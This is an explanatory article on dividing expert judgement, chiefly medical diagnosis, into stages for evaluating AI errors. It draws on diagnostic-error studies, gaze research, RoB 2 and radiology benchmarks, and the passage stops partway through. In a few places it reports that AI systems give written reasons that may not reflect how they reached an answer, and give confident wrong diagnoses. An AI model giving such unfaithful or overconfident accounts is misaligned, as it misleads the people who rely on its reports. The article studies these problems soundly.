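# Stepwise decomposition of expert reasoning as a basis for evaluating AI errors

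## What is a stepwise decomposition of expert judgement?

A stepwise decomposition of expert judgement divides one judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, into parts that a reviewer can examine separately. Medical teachers use this method to find where a student went wrong, and patient-safety researchers use it to find where a hospital did. Researchers have recently applied it to artificial intelligence, especially large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. These systems often write out reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can divide that reasoning into parts. In *ASCENT*, for example, Choi, Kim and Lee (2026) built 3,078 test problems from medical exam questions by dividing each case into findings, a provisional diagnosis and the reasons for it.

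In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman becomes short of breath ten days after a knee operation. She has a slight fever and a swollen calf. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that formed in a leg vein, broke loose and lodged in a lung artery. Her doctor consults an AI system that can ask for more information and recommend tests, but its diagnosis is pneumonia, a lung infection.

A pulmonary embolism can plausibly be mistaken for pneumonia. Both cause breathlessness and cough, an embolism sometimes brings fever, and lung tissue that has died behind a clot can look like infection on a chest X-ray. In *Characterization of pulmonary embolism events in patients with suspected pneumonia*, Kenig, Sigawi and colleagues (2026) studied 846 people who came to a Jerusalem hospital with signs of pneumonia and had a CT scan of the lung arteries, the test that shows such clots. The scan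 revealed an embolism in 106 of them, about one in eight. Doctors do not order that scan for everyone with suspected pneumonia, so the share among all such patients is presumably lower.

### The usual stages of diagnosis

Textbooks and committees divide diagnosis into different steps, but many versions resemble the account in the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an American expert committee. Clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they know enough to act. They then learn more from the patient's response to treatment. Medical teachers often add a step in which the clinician summarises the case in a sentence or so, which they call the problem representation. I.M. Matters' *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025), a report from a meeting of American internists,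 places this step just before the list of possible diagnoses.

Put together, these accounts give eight stages. Any one of the errors below is enough to turn the woman's embolism into pneumonia.

| Stage | Sound work on this patient | An error that ends in "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Gather findings | Ask about recent operations; have someone examine the legs | The system asks about neither and knows only of a breathless woman with a fever |
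| Summarise the problem | "Sudden breathlessness after knee surgery, with a swollen calf" | The system has all the facts, but its summary leaves out the surgery and the calf |
| List candidates | Put embolism high on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings | The list holds pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure |
| Choose tests | Ask for a CT scan of the lung arteries | The system asks only for a chest X-ray, which cannot rule out a clot |
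| Interpret results | Recognise that a shadow on the X-ray may be dead tissue behind a clot | The system takes the shadow for infection |
| Revise | Move embolism to the top when an ultrasound shows a clot in the leg | The system reads the ultrasound correctly, files the clot as a separate problem and leaves pneumonia first |
| Conclude | Check that the leading diagnosis explains all the findings | The system settles on pneumonia, which does not explain the calf |
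| Treat | Treat the likely clot and watch the response | The system recommends antibiotics and oxygen while the question is open; the oxygen eases her breathing, and the system credits the antibiotics and records pneumonia as confirmed |

The answer is the same in all eight cases, but each needs a different remedy. Training a system to read X-rays better would not help if it never asked about the knee. Among human doctors, listing the possible diagnoses seems to be a common weak point. *Time to diagnostic certainty for saddle pulmonary embolism in hospitalized patients* cites a study of physician-reported errors in which pulmonary embolism was the most frequently misdiagnosed condition, and nearly half the cases involved a failure or delay in considering it.

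Real failures also span several rows of the table. *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, a case report on a 63-year-old woman whose doctors first suspected a lung infection, gives several reasons for the failure. Her symptoms closely resembled pneumonia. An inexperienced clinician attributed her warning signs to age and a tendency of the blood to clot, and did not promptly start the tests for embolism. The hospital also lacked the equipment for a full scan of the lung arteries. The facts of her case are not enough to single out one stage as the error.

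### Stages and steps

A stage is a part of the task that the evaluation's designers define in advance and keep the same for every patient. A step is one statement or inference in a particular piece of written reasoning.

Suppose that before answering, the system writes that the woman has a fever, that her X-ray shows a shadow, that fever with a shadow points to infection, and that she therefore has pneumonia. Researchers call such a text a reasoning trace. The four steps in this one cover the stages of gathering, interpreting and concluding, but none of them lists candidate diagnoses.

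A reviewer who goes through the trace sentence by sentence can mark the inference from shadow to infection as too quick, but has no way to mark a missing step. A reviewer who has the eight stages in hand will notice at once that the system never drew up a list. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, a scoring scheme they have not yet tested, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) grade whether the inferences in a response are defensible and, separately, whether the critical ones are present.

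### Task, thought and argument

The phrase "clinical reasoning" covers several things. For *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 625 papers and found 110 other terms for it, some naming a process and others a result or a purpose. Three things matter for evaluating AI systems: the task, the expert's mental process and the written argument. A reviewer can divide any of them into parts.

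The task is the work to be done, regardless of who does it or how. In *What physicians reason about during admission case review*, Juma and Goldszmidt (2016) searched recordings of 38 discussions between trainees and senior doctors for a list of 24 tasks, such as selecting investigations and weighing treatments. They found all 24 and added two more. The discussions contained about 18 tasks on average, in no fixed sequence. The list is a good inventory of what doctors reason about, but it doesn't show how they do that reasoning.

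How an expert reaches a judgement is a mental process. An experienced doctor may suspect an embolism within seconds of seeing a woman's leg and only then look for reasons. Psychologists disagree about how far such thinking happens in stages.

The written argument is what the expert or the AI system writes down. Philosophers of science have long distinguished it from the thinking behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the underlying distinction between generating new knowledge and assessing it to the nineteenth century. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" for the way a theory actually develops and "context of justification" for its rational reconstruction in 1938. A doctor's note in the hospital record is a reconstruction of this kind.

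Evidence for one of these divisions is not evidence for the others. To prepare for a review of breathless patients' records, Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues had seven experienced internists agree on the best way to investigate breathlessness (*Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, 2009). Their agreement supports a division of the task, but it does not show that any of the seven thinks in that order. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo point out that R-IDEA, a scale for grading hospital admission notes, measures how well a doctor writes reasoning down (*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, 2026). A high score need not mean that the written reasons drove the decision. An AI system's written reasons may be even further from what produced its answer. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which turns a model's written diagnosis into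 a diagram, therefore describes its subject as expressed reasoning and makes no claim about the model's internal workings.

A general rule in educational testing is that evidence of validity does not "travel" with a test to new uses, as Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022) write in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*. Evidence that an exam identifies students who may pass a paediatrics course would not justify using the same exam to license paediatricians. Their warning is about exams for people, but it applies at least as strongly to using a division of reasoning into steps from medical teaching to evaluate an AI's output.

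### Outcome evaluation and process evaluation

Outcome evaluation scores only the final answer, while process evaluation scores the stages or steps that lead to it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two in AI research, using school arithmetic, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model that learned from final answers alone gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, about the same as the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate worked human solutions. Among the right answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in the working for 19.8% from the first model and 11.4% from the second. Grading only the answers would have missed this difference. The raters often disagreed, so the step-error rates are rough.

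People also reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, gave 148 medical students a series of simulated patients, most of them breathless, and asked for a diagnosis with a justification. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 80 (7%) came with a faulty explanation, such as a misread heart tracing, and 13 (1%) were guesses. The researchers counted a guess only when the student admitted to it, so 1% is probably too low. They also graded explanations that students wrote after the fact, and concluded from them that the students' thinking was sound in the other 92% of cases, without evidence that the explanations matched the thinking.

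Process evaluation has limits too. Zwaan and colleagues note that a correct process can lead to a wrong diagnosis when a disease is rare or presents unusually. The patients in Jerusalem show how little evidence a careful doctor may have. Kenig and colleagues tested three blood markers, including D-dimer, a substance that rises when the body breaks down clots, to see how well each distinguished patients with an embolism from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the markers scored between 0.53 and 0.62. A reviewer who graded only the process might pass every step of a diagnosis that left a clot untreated. A strict reviewer might also fail a doctor who took a good shortcut. A fluent AI system might get full marks for an explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

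### Why anyone would check the stages

The most obvious advantage of dividing judgement into stages is that it shows where a fault occurred. Specialists in laboratory medicine already divide a test into phases, from the doctor's choice of test, through the handling and analysis of the sample, to the doctor's use of the result. The National Academies report that the analysis itself is the phase least prone to error, while the choice of test is a key point of weakness. Counting wrong diagnoses could not have revealed this. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes a similar scheme that is widely used to sort diagnostic errors, the DEER taxonomy, whose seven headings run from the patient's access to care to follow-up. Zwaan and colleagues used a slightly finer division. For history, examination, laboratory results and imaging, their reviewers asked separately whether the doctor had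 collected the right information and whether the doctor had interpreted it correctly. For the invented patient, this distinguishes a system that never obtained the information about the swollen calf from one that had it but drew no conclusion from it.

Stepwise checking also catches correct answers reached through bad reasoning, which matters because the same reasoning can give wrong answers in other cases. A system that answered "embolism" for every breathless patient would be right about this woman but would harm most of the others.

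At its most ambitious, stepwise decomposition is meant to let people check judgements they could not have made themselves. Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Nobody can wait for the outcome of a long-range forecast or policy decision, so people can only judge whether the work proceeds sensibly. Ought proposed breaking such tasks into short pieces that each make sense on their own and that a person can assess. For example, a hospital clerk who could not diagnose an embolism could still confirm that the system's summary mentions the patient's operation.

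The same clerk could not identify the shadow on the X-ray. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses how people might supervise research done by AI, says that decomposition helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but that some pieces will remain hard judgement calls on which experts differ. Nobody has a general account of which tasks meet that condition, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists this as an open question.

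### Four conditions

This depends on four conditions. A reviewer must be able to tell the stages apart, each stage must have a standard of correctness, the stages together must cover what matters, and sound stages must yield a sound judgement.

The stages are harder to tell apart than they look in the table of errors. If the system's summary leaves out the knee operation and its list of possible diagnoses leaves out embolism, a reviewer may count one error or two. Juma and Goldszmidt found that a single passage of conversation could serve several reasoning tasks, and they read every transcript at least five times before settling how to classify the passages.

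Standards of correctness exist for some stages but barely for others. Whether the woman had surgery is a matter of fact, but competent doctors may disagree about how high embolism should rank on the list before any test. Zwaan and colleagues restricted their study to a single symptom partly because the best process is easier to define for a uniform group of patients, which suggests that defining a standard takes a lot of work. Logic can't supply a standard either, because diagnostic inferences are mostly probable rather than certain. Jiang and colleagues' proposed rubric therefore requires only that each inference be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, and someone has to decide what that means for each case.

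Gaps in a list of stages are easy to miss, because a reviewer who works from the list checks only what is on it. The eight stages don't cover whether the hospital has a scanner, which mattered for the 63-year-old woman in the case report. They also omit assessing her ability to make decisions about her own care, one of the two tasks that Juma and Goldszmidt had to add to their list.

The last condition concerns how the parts combine. Suppose the system puts pneumonia first because it is more common, asks for an X-ray first because it is quick, and reads the shadow as infection because a shadow with a fever often is. Each choice leaves some chance that the woman has a clot. A reviewer who assesses each choice separately may find each chance tolerable, and the woman will go home with antibiotics unless someone also asks how large the chances are together.

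## What justifies a particular division into stages?

The eight stages in the table of errors are only one way to divide a diagnosis. Juma and Goldszmidt list more than three times as many tasks. A reviewer who reports that an AI system "failed at interpretation" assumes there is a good reason to treat interpretation as a separate part of the work.

Designers of such schemes have justified their stages in five ways: by observing experts, laying down rules, sorting past errors, running experiments, or adopting a profession's customs. These justifications support very different claims.

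### Watching experts

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the classic study of doctors at work, *Medical Problem Solving*, in 1978. The doctors in the study thought aloud while questioning actors who played patients. The researchers used the recordings to divide the doctors' reasoning into four parts: a doctor collects cues, forms hypotheses (usually within minutes), interprets the cues in light of those hypotheses, and weighs the hypotheses against each other. All four parts appear under other names among the eight stages in the table.

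A study like this supports the claim that experts do these things, or at least report doing them, but it doesn't show that doing them makes someone an expert. Elstein's team compared doctors named by colleagues as outstanding diagnosticians with other doctors and found no clear difference in how the two groups approached the task.

Thinking aloud also reveals only what the thinker notices. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then, on some trials, clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A radiologist may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that she checked the whole lung.

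Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody avoided this problem by recording gaze. In their 1978 study, clinicians searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer, while a device followed their eyes. The researchers then sorted each missed nodule by what the eyes had done, using a rule that Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) set out in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*:

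- If the gaze never settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the miss was a search error. On a screen sixty centimetres away, 2.8 degrees is about three centimetres.
- If the gaze settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, the miss was a recognition error. The radiologist had looked at the nodule without picking it out from its background.
- If the gaze stayed longer than that, the miss was a decision error. The radiologist had presumably noticed something and dismissed it.

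About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The radiologist had looked straight at the nodule in the recognition and decision errors, which together made up about 70% of the misses.

This is a better foundation than what experts say about their own thinking, because it doesn't depend on their accounts being accurate. It also helps identify remedies, since a reader who never looked at the nodule needs a better search pattern, while one who stared at it and moved on needs better criteria for what to report. Some evidence supports the second remedy. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that performance improved by 16% when readers had a second look at an image with feedback on where their gaze had lingered. In other settings that Wu and Wolfe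 cite, gaze feedback helped little.

The 600-millisecond cut-off is the weakest part of the scheme. Different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of how people overlook one abnormality after finding another. This matters less for misses far from the cut-off. The lung cancer review cites a study in which readers looked at some nodules but still missed them, after spending an average of 3.1 seconds on each, about five times the cut-off. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in a stack of lung scans. Their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds, well below the cut-off, which suggests a failure of recognition. However, even a long look doesn't prove that the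 reader made a decision, because people can stare at a spot without asking themselves what it is.

The share of errors at each stage also changes with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of work on three-dimensional scans, reports relatively few decision errors in chest CT, which shows the lungs as a stack of slices. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The shares also vary with the reader's habits. Some radiologists, called drillers, keep their eyes on one region and scroll quickly through the slices, while scanners look widely over each slice before moving on. The lung cancer review puts search errors at 30% for drillers and 60% for scanners. The 1978 figures describe people reading chest films, so a hospital can't use them to determine where its CT readers fail today.

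A division into stages can be useful for classifying errors even when it poorly describes the order in which experts work. Kundel and Nodine first assumed that a radiologist searches and then recognises, but they later reversed that order for experts, as Brunyé and colleagues recount. Experts' eyes often go to an abnormality almost at once, and radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for only a fifth of a second still classified about 70% correctly. The three-way sorting of misses remains usable after this change, because it depends only on where the eyes rested and for how long.

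### Stages made by rules

Some stages exist because somebody wrote them into a procedure. Before medical reviewers combine the results of several trials, they judge how much flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. Many use RoB 2, a tool that an international group of methodologists published in 2019.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels in the tool. A reviewer first answers 22 "signalling questions" about how the researchers ran the trial. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and not applicable. Rules then convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each of five domains, such as missing data or outcome measurement. The overall rating generally matches that of the worst-rated domain.

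Suppose that a trial compares two treatments for pulmonary embolism. The domain that covers randomisation has three questions: whether the allocation of patients to treatments was random, whether the researchers concealed it from the staff who enrolled patients, and whether differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation.

- If staff could see which treatment the next patient would get, the domain is at high risk whatever the other answers are.
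- If the allocation was random and concealed and the groups look alike, the risk is low.
- If the groups look alike but the published report is silent on concealment, the domain gets "some concerns". The trial as a whole then gets at least "some concerns", even if the other four domains are spotless.

A reviewer who answers that staff could see the allocations and then rates the domain as low risk has made a mistake by definition, whether the reviewer is a professor, a student or a language model. This justification is not a theory of how people think, but it gives a clearer standard for the links between stages than any other. Huang and colleagues use it to test whether language models' answers at one level agree with their answers at the next.

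The rules are clear, but they govern only what follows from the answers. Two careful reviewers may read the same vague sentence about sealed envelopes and answer "probably yes" and "no information", then apply every rule correctly and reach different ratings. The rules might also be bad. Evidence supports some of them, since trials that don't conceal the allocation tend to report larger benefits, but experts had to agree among themselves on where "some concerns" ends and "high risk" begins. A reviewer who follows the procedure perfectly has shown that the rating conforms to RoB 2, but this doesn't show that the trial is sound.

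RoB 2 also leaves more to the reviewer's judgment than it seems to. Huang and colleagues note that its rules only propose the domain ratings, and that concerns in several domains can push the overall rating up to high risk. Yet in the same paper they call the tool a "strict, algorithmic pipeline that eliminates subjective guesswork", and their formula for the overall rating uses only the worst domain. A reviewer who raised the overall rating because of concerns in several domains would be using the tool as its designers intended, but the result would not match the formula. Anyone who turns a professional procedure into an automatic check has to decide how to handle the discretion it leaves to its users.

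### Sorting past errors

Other schemes start from diagnoses that went wrong. In 2005 Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon published a study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. They collected the cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. System problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the cases, and cognitive problems contributed to 74%. They divided the cognitive problems into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. The most common single problem was premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others.

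A scheme of this kind has an advantage over one drawn from watching good doctors, because every heading corresponds to something that has harmed patients. But the headings are a reviewer's interpretation of a record, written when the outcome was already known. Graber's team attributed only about 3% of the problems to gaps in knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* that such reviews show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but leave the cause uncertain.

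In their example, doctors wrongly diagnosed sepsis in a patient whose raised white cell count was caused by a bone marrow disorder. A reviewer may conclude that the doctors gave the cell count too much weight. But they may have done so because they had never learned that the marrow disorder can look like sepsis. In that case, reading about the disorder in a textbook might help them, while a course on avoiding bias would not help much.

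Mamede and colleagues tested the idea on 62 hospital residents in Rotterdam. The residents first read cases of certain diseases, such as inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had a different disease that resembled one from the reading. Finally, they took a quick test of their knowledge of the findings that distinguish the similar diseases. On the four cases where the earlier reading could mislead them, residents with less of this knowledge wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those with more. On the other four cases, the two groups hardly differed. The evidence is only suggestive, because among the less knowledgeable residents, the increase in errors that the researchers attributed to the earlier reading narrowly missed statistical significance. Even so, a hospital could plausibly record an error as bias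 when the cause was a lack of knowledge.

The DEER taxonomy classifies failures in more detail than Graber's three groups do. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) applied it to 347 patients from five Swiss hospitals. Two doctors read each record and found diagnostic errors in 52 patients. The most common failure, which affected 40 of the 52, was considering the correct diagnosis late or not at all.

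One of their patients resembles the invented woman with the swollen calf. Doctors had paused the blood thinner this patient took because of earlier clots. Three days later the patient developed sharp chest pain, then breathlessness and fever. The team suspected pneumonia, but a chest X-ray showed no sign of it, and they chose to wait. Later that day the patient collapsed, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. The reviewers marked failures in the use of the history, the use of the physical examination, the ordering of tests and the assessment.

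That spread was typical. The reviewers found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error, so DEER gave them a range of factors for each error rather than a single point of failure. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) reported a similar pattern in English general practice. They reviewed 2,057 consultations and found 89 missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis, 72% of which involved breakdowns in two or more parts of the process.

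Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues used a different scheme, Safer Dx, which matters when comparing figures. Safer Dx has five headings and groups test ordering with history-taking and examination as part of the consultation, while DEER counts it under testing. If the invented woman's doctor took a perfect history but never ordered the CT scan, DEER would place the failure in testing and Safer Dx would place it in the consultation. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues report that problems in the consultation contributed to 68% of the missed opportunities, but some unknown part of that figure depends on the choice to count test ordering as part of the consultation.

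Schemes of this kind are good checklists. A reviewer can use them to decide where to look, and a hospital can use them to count errors under the same headings each year. They are much weaker as evidence that the headings correspond to separate causes.

All these errors were made by people. *Radiology's Last Exam*, or RadLE, is a test of 50 difficult medical images on which researchers at Ashoka University in India compared AI models with radiologists. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, also read the models' reasoning traces and proposed a taxonomy of their errors. It has three main groups:

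- Perceptual errors: the model misses a visible finding, reports one that isn't there, or puts it in the wrong part of the body.
- Interpretive errors: the model links a finding to the wrong disease, or stops before it has considered the alternatives.
- Communication errors: the conclusion contradicts the findings that the model has just listed.

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a ballooning at the lower end of a ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. It then reported many cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it described flattened diaphragms and overinflated lungs but concluded that the chest X-ray was normal.

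Datta and colleagues based their taxonomy on two classifications of human errors in radiology. They dropped the categories that didn't apply to a single image without a patient history, and adapted the rest to the AI errors they saw in the traces. They give examples of each type but no counts, so their remark that perceptual errors were prevalent is hard to check.

Some of the examples can be read another way. In one trace, GPT-5 settled on a diagnosis and added that no further explanation was needed. The researchers classify this as premature closure, but they had instructed the model to give a single diagnosis and no explanation, so it may simply have been restating those instructions.

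### Experiments that separate the parts

None of the evidence so far comes from changing one part of a judgement and checking whether the other parts stay the same. In 1969, the psychologist Saul Sternberg developed a way to do this for tasks that take less than a second.

Suppose a person sees a digit and presses a matching key. If recognising the digit and choosing the key are successive stages, the total time is the sum of their times. Blurring the digit should then slow only the recognition, and a confusing arrangement of keys should slow only the choice. In Sternberg's additive-factors method, the experimenter applies each difficulty alone and then both together. The table gives invented figures for two stages. The middle column shows times, and the last column shows success rates, assuming that the answer is right only when both stages succeed and that success at one stage is independent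 of success at the other.

| Condition | Mean time in milliseconds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages easy | 200 + 300 = 500 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| First stage harder | 260 + 300 = 560 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Second stage harder | 200 + 390 = 590 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Both stages harder | 260 + 390 = 650 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

The first difficulty adds 60 milliseconds and the second adds 90, whether or not the other is present. If the person had taken 700 milliseconds with both difficulties instead of 650, the extra 50 would suggest that they affect some stage in common, or that the stages don't run one after the other.

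When independent stages must all succeed, their success rates multiply, so a difficulty in one stage lowers the overall rate by a constant proportion rather than a constant number of percentage points. The first difficulty lowers the rate by 24 percentage points when the second stage is easy (from 0.72 to 0.48) and by 12 points when it is hard (from 0.36 to 0.24), but in both cases the rate falls to two thirds of what it was. A researcher who expected the losses to add up would wrongly conclude that the stages interfere with each other. Multiplication also makes long chains fragile. If eight independent stages each succeed 95% of the time, all eight succeed only about 66% of the time.

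The two tests also rest on different assumptions. Average times add up even when stage durations are correlated, as long as the stages run one after another and each difficulty affects only one stage. Success rates multiply only if the stages are also independent and there is no other route to the right answer, such as a lucky guess or a later stage that repairs an earlier mistake.

Sternberg later generalised the idea as separate modifiability, under which two parts of a process are distinct if each can be changed without changing the other. This is the most demanding of the five justifications, and it supports the strongest claim, that the parts really are separate in the system under test. However, the method doesn't determine the stages' order or names. Additivity also doesn't prove that stages are discrete, since James McClelland showed in 1979 that processes which overlap in time can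 produce nearly the same pattern. And a diagnosis that takes two days and returns to earlier steps is a very different task from pressing a key.

AI systems are in some ways better subjects for such experiments than people, because a researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results. For the woman with the embolism, the researcher could blur the X-ray in half the runs and put the mention of the knee operation deep in a long record in half, so that a quarter of the runs have both problems. If reading the image and using the history are independent and the diagnosis needs both, the success rates will follow the pattern in the last column. If the model can reach the diagnosis from either source alone, the rates won't follow that pattern, which would show that a fault in one part need not cause a wrong answer.

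Existing results suggest that perception and reasoning may be separable in this way. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from the lowest to the highest increased the time per image from about 10 seconds to about 66, but raised accuracy only from 25% to 26%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on non-medical tasks that people find easy, and found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. More reasoning therefore seems to improve one part of these systems and leave another nearly unchanged. To show separate modifiability, somebody would also have to improve a model's perception without affecting its reasoning, and measure both within the same task.

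### Following a profession's custom

Fingerprint examiners divide their work into analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). An examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and decides whether it has enough detail to use. She then compares it with a print from a known person and judges whether the two have the same source. A second examiner checks the result. For years, examiners in American courts cited ACE-V as the scientific method behind their conclusions.

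In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a committee of the US National Research Council found ACE-V too loosely specified to count as a validated method. The names of its four stages don't establish how much detail is enough or how many differences rule out a match. Two examiners can therefore follow all the steps and still disagree, and the steps don't protect either of them from bias.

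The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) returned to the question in 2016 and asked for a different kind of evidence. It considered a method that depends on human judgement valid only if studies show how often examiners get the right answer on prints whose source the researchers know. By then there were two suitable studies of fingerprints, and PCAST accepted the method on that basis but warned about false matches. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on the other. Both studies scored the examiners' final answers, so the names of the four steps contributed nothing to the method's validation.

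The stage names are still useful. PCAST pointed to research by FBI scientists showing that examiners often change the features they marked in a crime-scene print after seeing a print that seems to match. It therefore wanted examiners to complete and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's print. A laboratory can enforce that order only if it treats analysis as a separate stage. It can then test whether the rule reduces errors.

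Lawyers have a similar convention, which American law schools teach as issue, rule, application and conclusion. If the woman with the embolism sued the hospital, the issue would be whether her doctor was negligent. The rule would be the standard of care that the law expects of a competent doctor, and the application would compare that standard with her doctor's conduct, including his failure to order a scan. The conclusion would be that he was or wasn't negligent. Like a doctor's note in the hospital record, an argument set out this way is a reconstruction, and judges need not think in that order.

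Like the eight stages, the four headings make a missing part easy to spot. But the missing part may not have caused a wrong conclusion, and an argument with all four parts can still be wrong. When an evaluator asks a language model to fill in the four headings, the result will be easier to read and may therefore look more reliable than it is.

### From human experts to AI systems

Rules carry over easily to AI systems because they apply to what the reviewer writes down. Professional formats also carry over, though they may not justify much. The other justifications depend on facts about people, and AI systems may fail in different places than people do.

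There is evidence that models' weak points differ from people's. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best scored 94.8%. The correlation between how hard questions were for human candidates and for the models was 0.40, on a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty. The researchers' simulation suggested it should have been about 0.63 if the models were simply better candidates who found the same things hard. When the models were wrong, they did not particularly favour the wrong answers that people most often chose. They also had particular trouble with questions that included images, even when they could see the image. The study covered only one year's exams, with one run for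 each set-up, and such high scores leave few errors to study. Multiple-choice answers also don't reveal which stage failed. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a list of human weak points covers the models' weak points.

Kelly and colleagues found something similar with easy questions. Their test includes counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 73% of the wrong answers across all the models came from errors in visual perception. A scheme based on human doctors' errors would give little space to miscounting.

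Gaze studies provide the clearest example of a division into stages that loses its justification when applied to AI. Kundel's three types of error depend on where the radiologist looked and for how long. A language model has no eyes to track, so nothing corresponds to the 2.8 degrees or the 600 milliseconds, and "search error" is no longer defined. RadLE labels every trace that fails to mention a visible finding as under-detection, which it classes as a perceptual error. But nearly half the nodules that radiologists missed in the 1978 study were ones they had looked at for some time and then dismissed. If models sometimes do the equivalent, a trace that omits the finding won't reveal it, and an engineer who responds by improving the model's vision may be fixing the wrong part.

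Errors also go out of date faster in AI than in medicine. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83% on RadLE, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of the five models, 30%. By 20 November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had passed the trainees, scoring 51% through the public website and an average of 57% over three runs through the API (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). The paper also describes a case of appendicitis in which GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and wavered between other diagnoses. Gemini found the appendix, listed the signs of inflammation and ruled out five alternatives. The examples in the taxonomy all came from GPT-5, so some of them may already describe faults that current models no longer have.

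A second version of the test followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. The main score now also accounts for confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this score, the radiologists got 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

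Deciding whether to answer at all is arguably a separate stage. Kundel's scheme does not include it, and neither does the first RadLE taxonomy, for which the RadLE team had forbidden the models to express any uncertainty. DEER comes closest, with a heading for failures to refer a patient to a specialist. The RadLE team has announced a new error taxonomy for the second version of the test.

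## Do experts reason in stages?

Doctors usually have several diagnoses in mind within minutes, and they use those diagnoses to choose the rest of their questions. If the illness is familiar, they may recognise it at once, without any intermediate steps that they could describe. They don't seem to follow the eight stages in order, which would mean finishing their questions to the breathless woman before considering what was wrong with her.

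This makes reasoning harder to score in practice. When medical examiners scored doctors action by action, experienced doctors did worse than students on some cases.

### Early hypotheses

In the 1970s, a team at McMaster University in Canada also studied consultations with actors, as Elstein's team did in Michigan. The McMaster team played back a video of each consultation and asked the doctors and students what they had been thinking. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that both teams found the same general pattern, in which participants formed hypotheses early and then searched for information to confirm or exclude them. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion.

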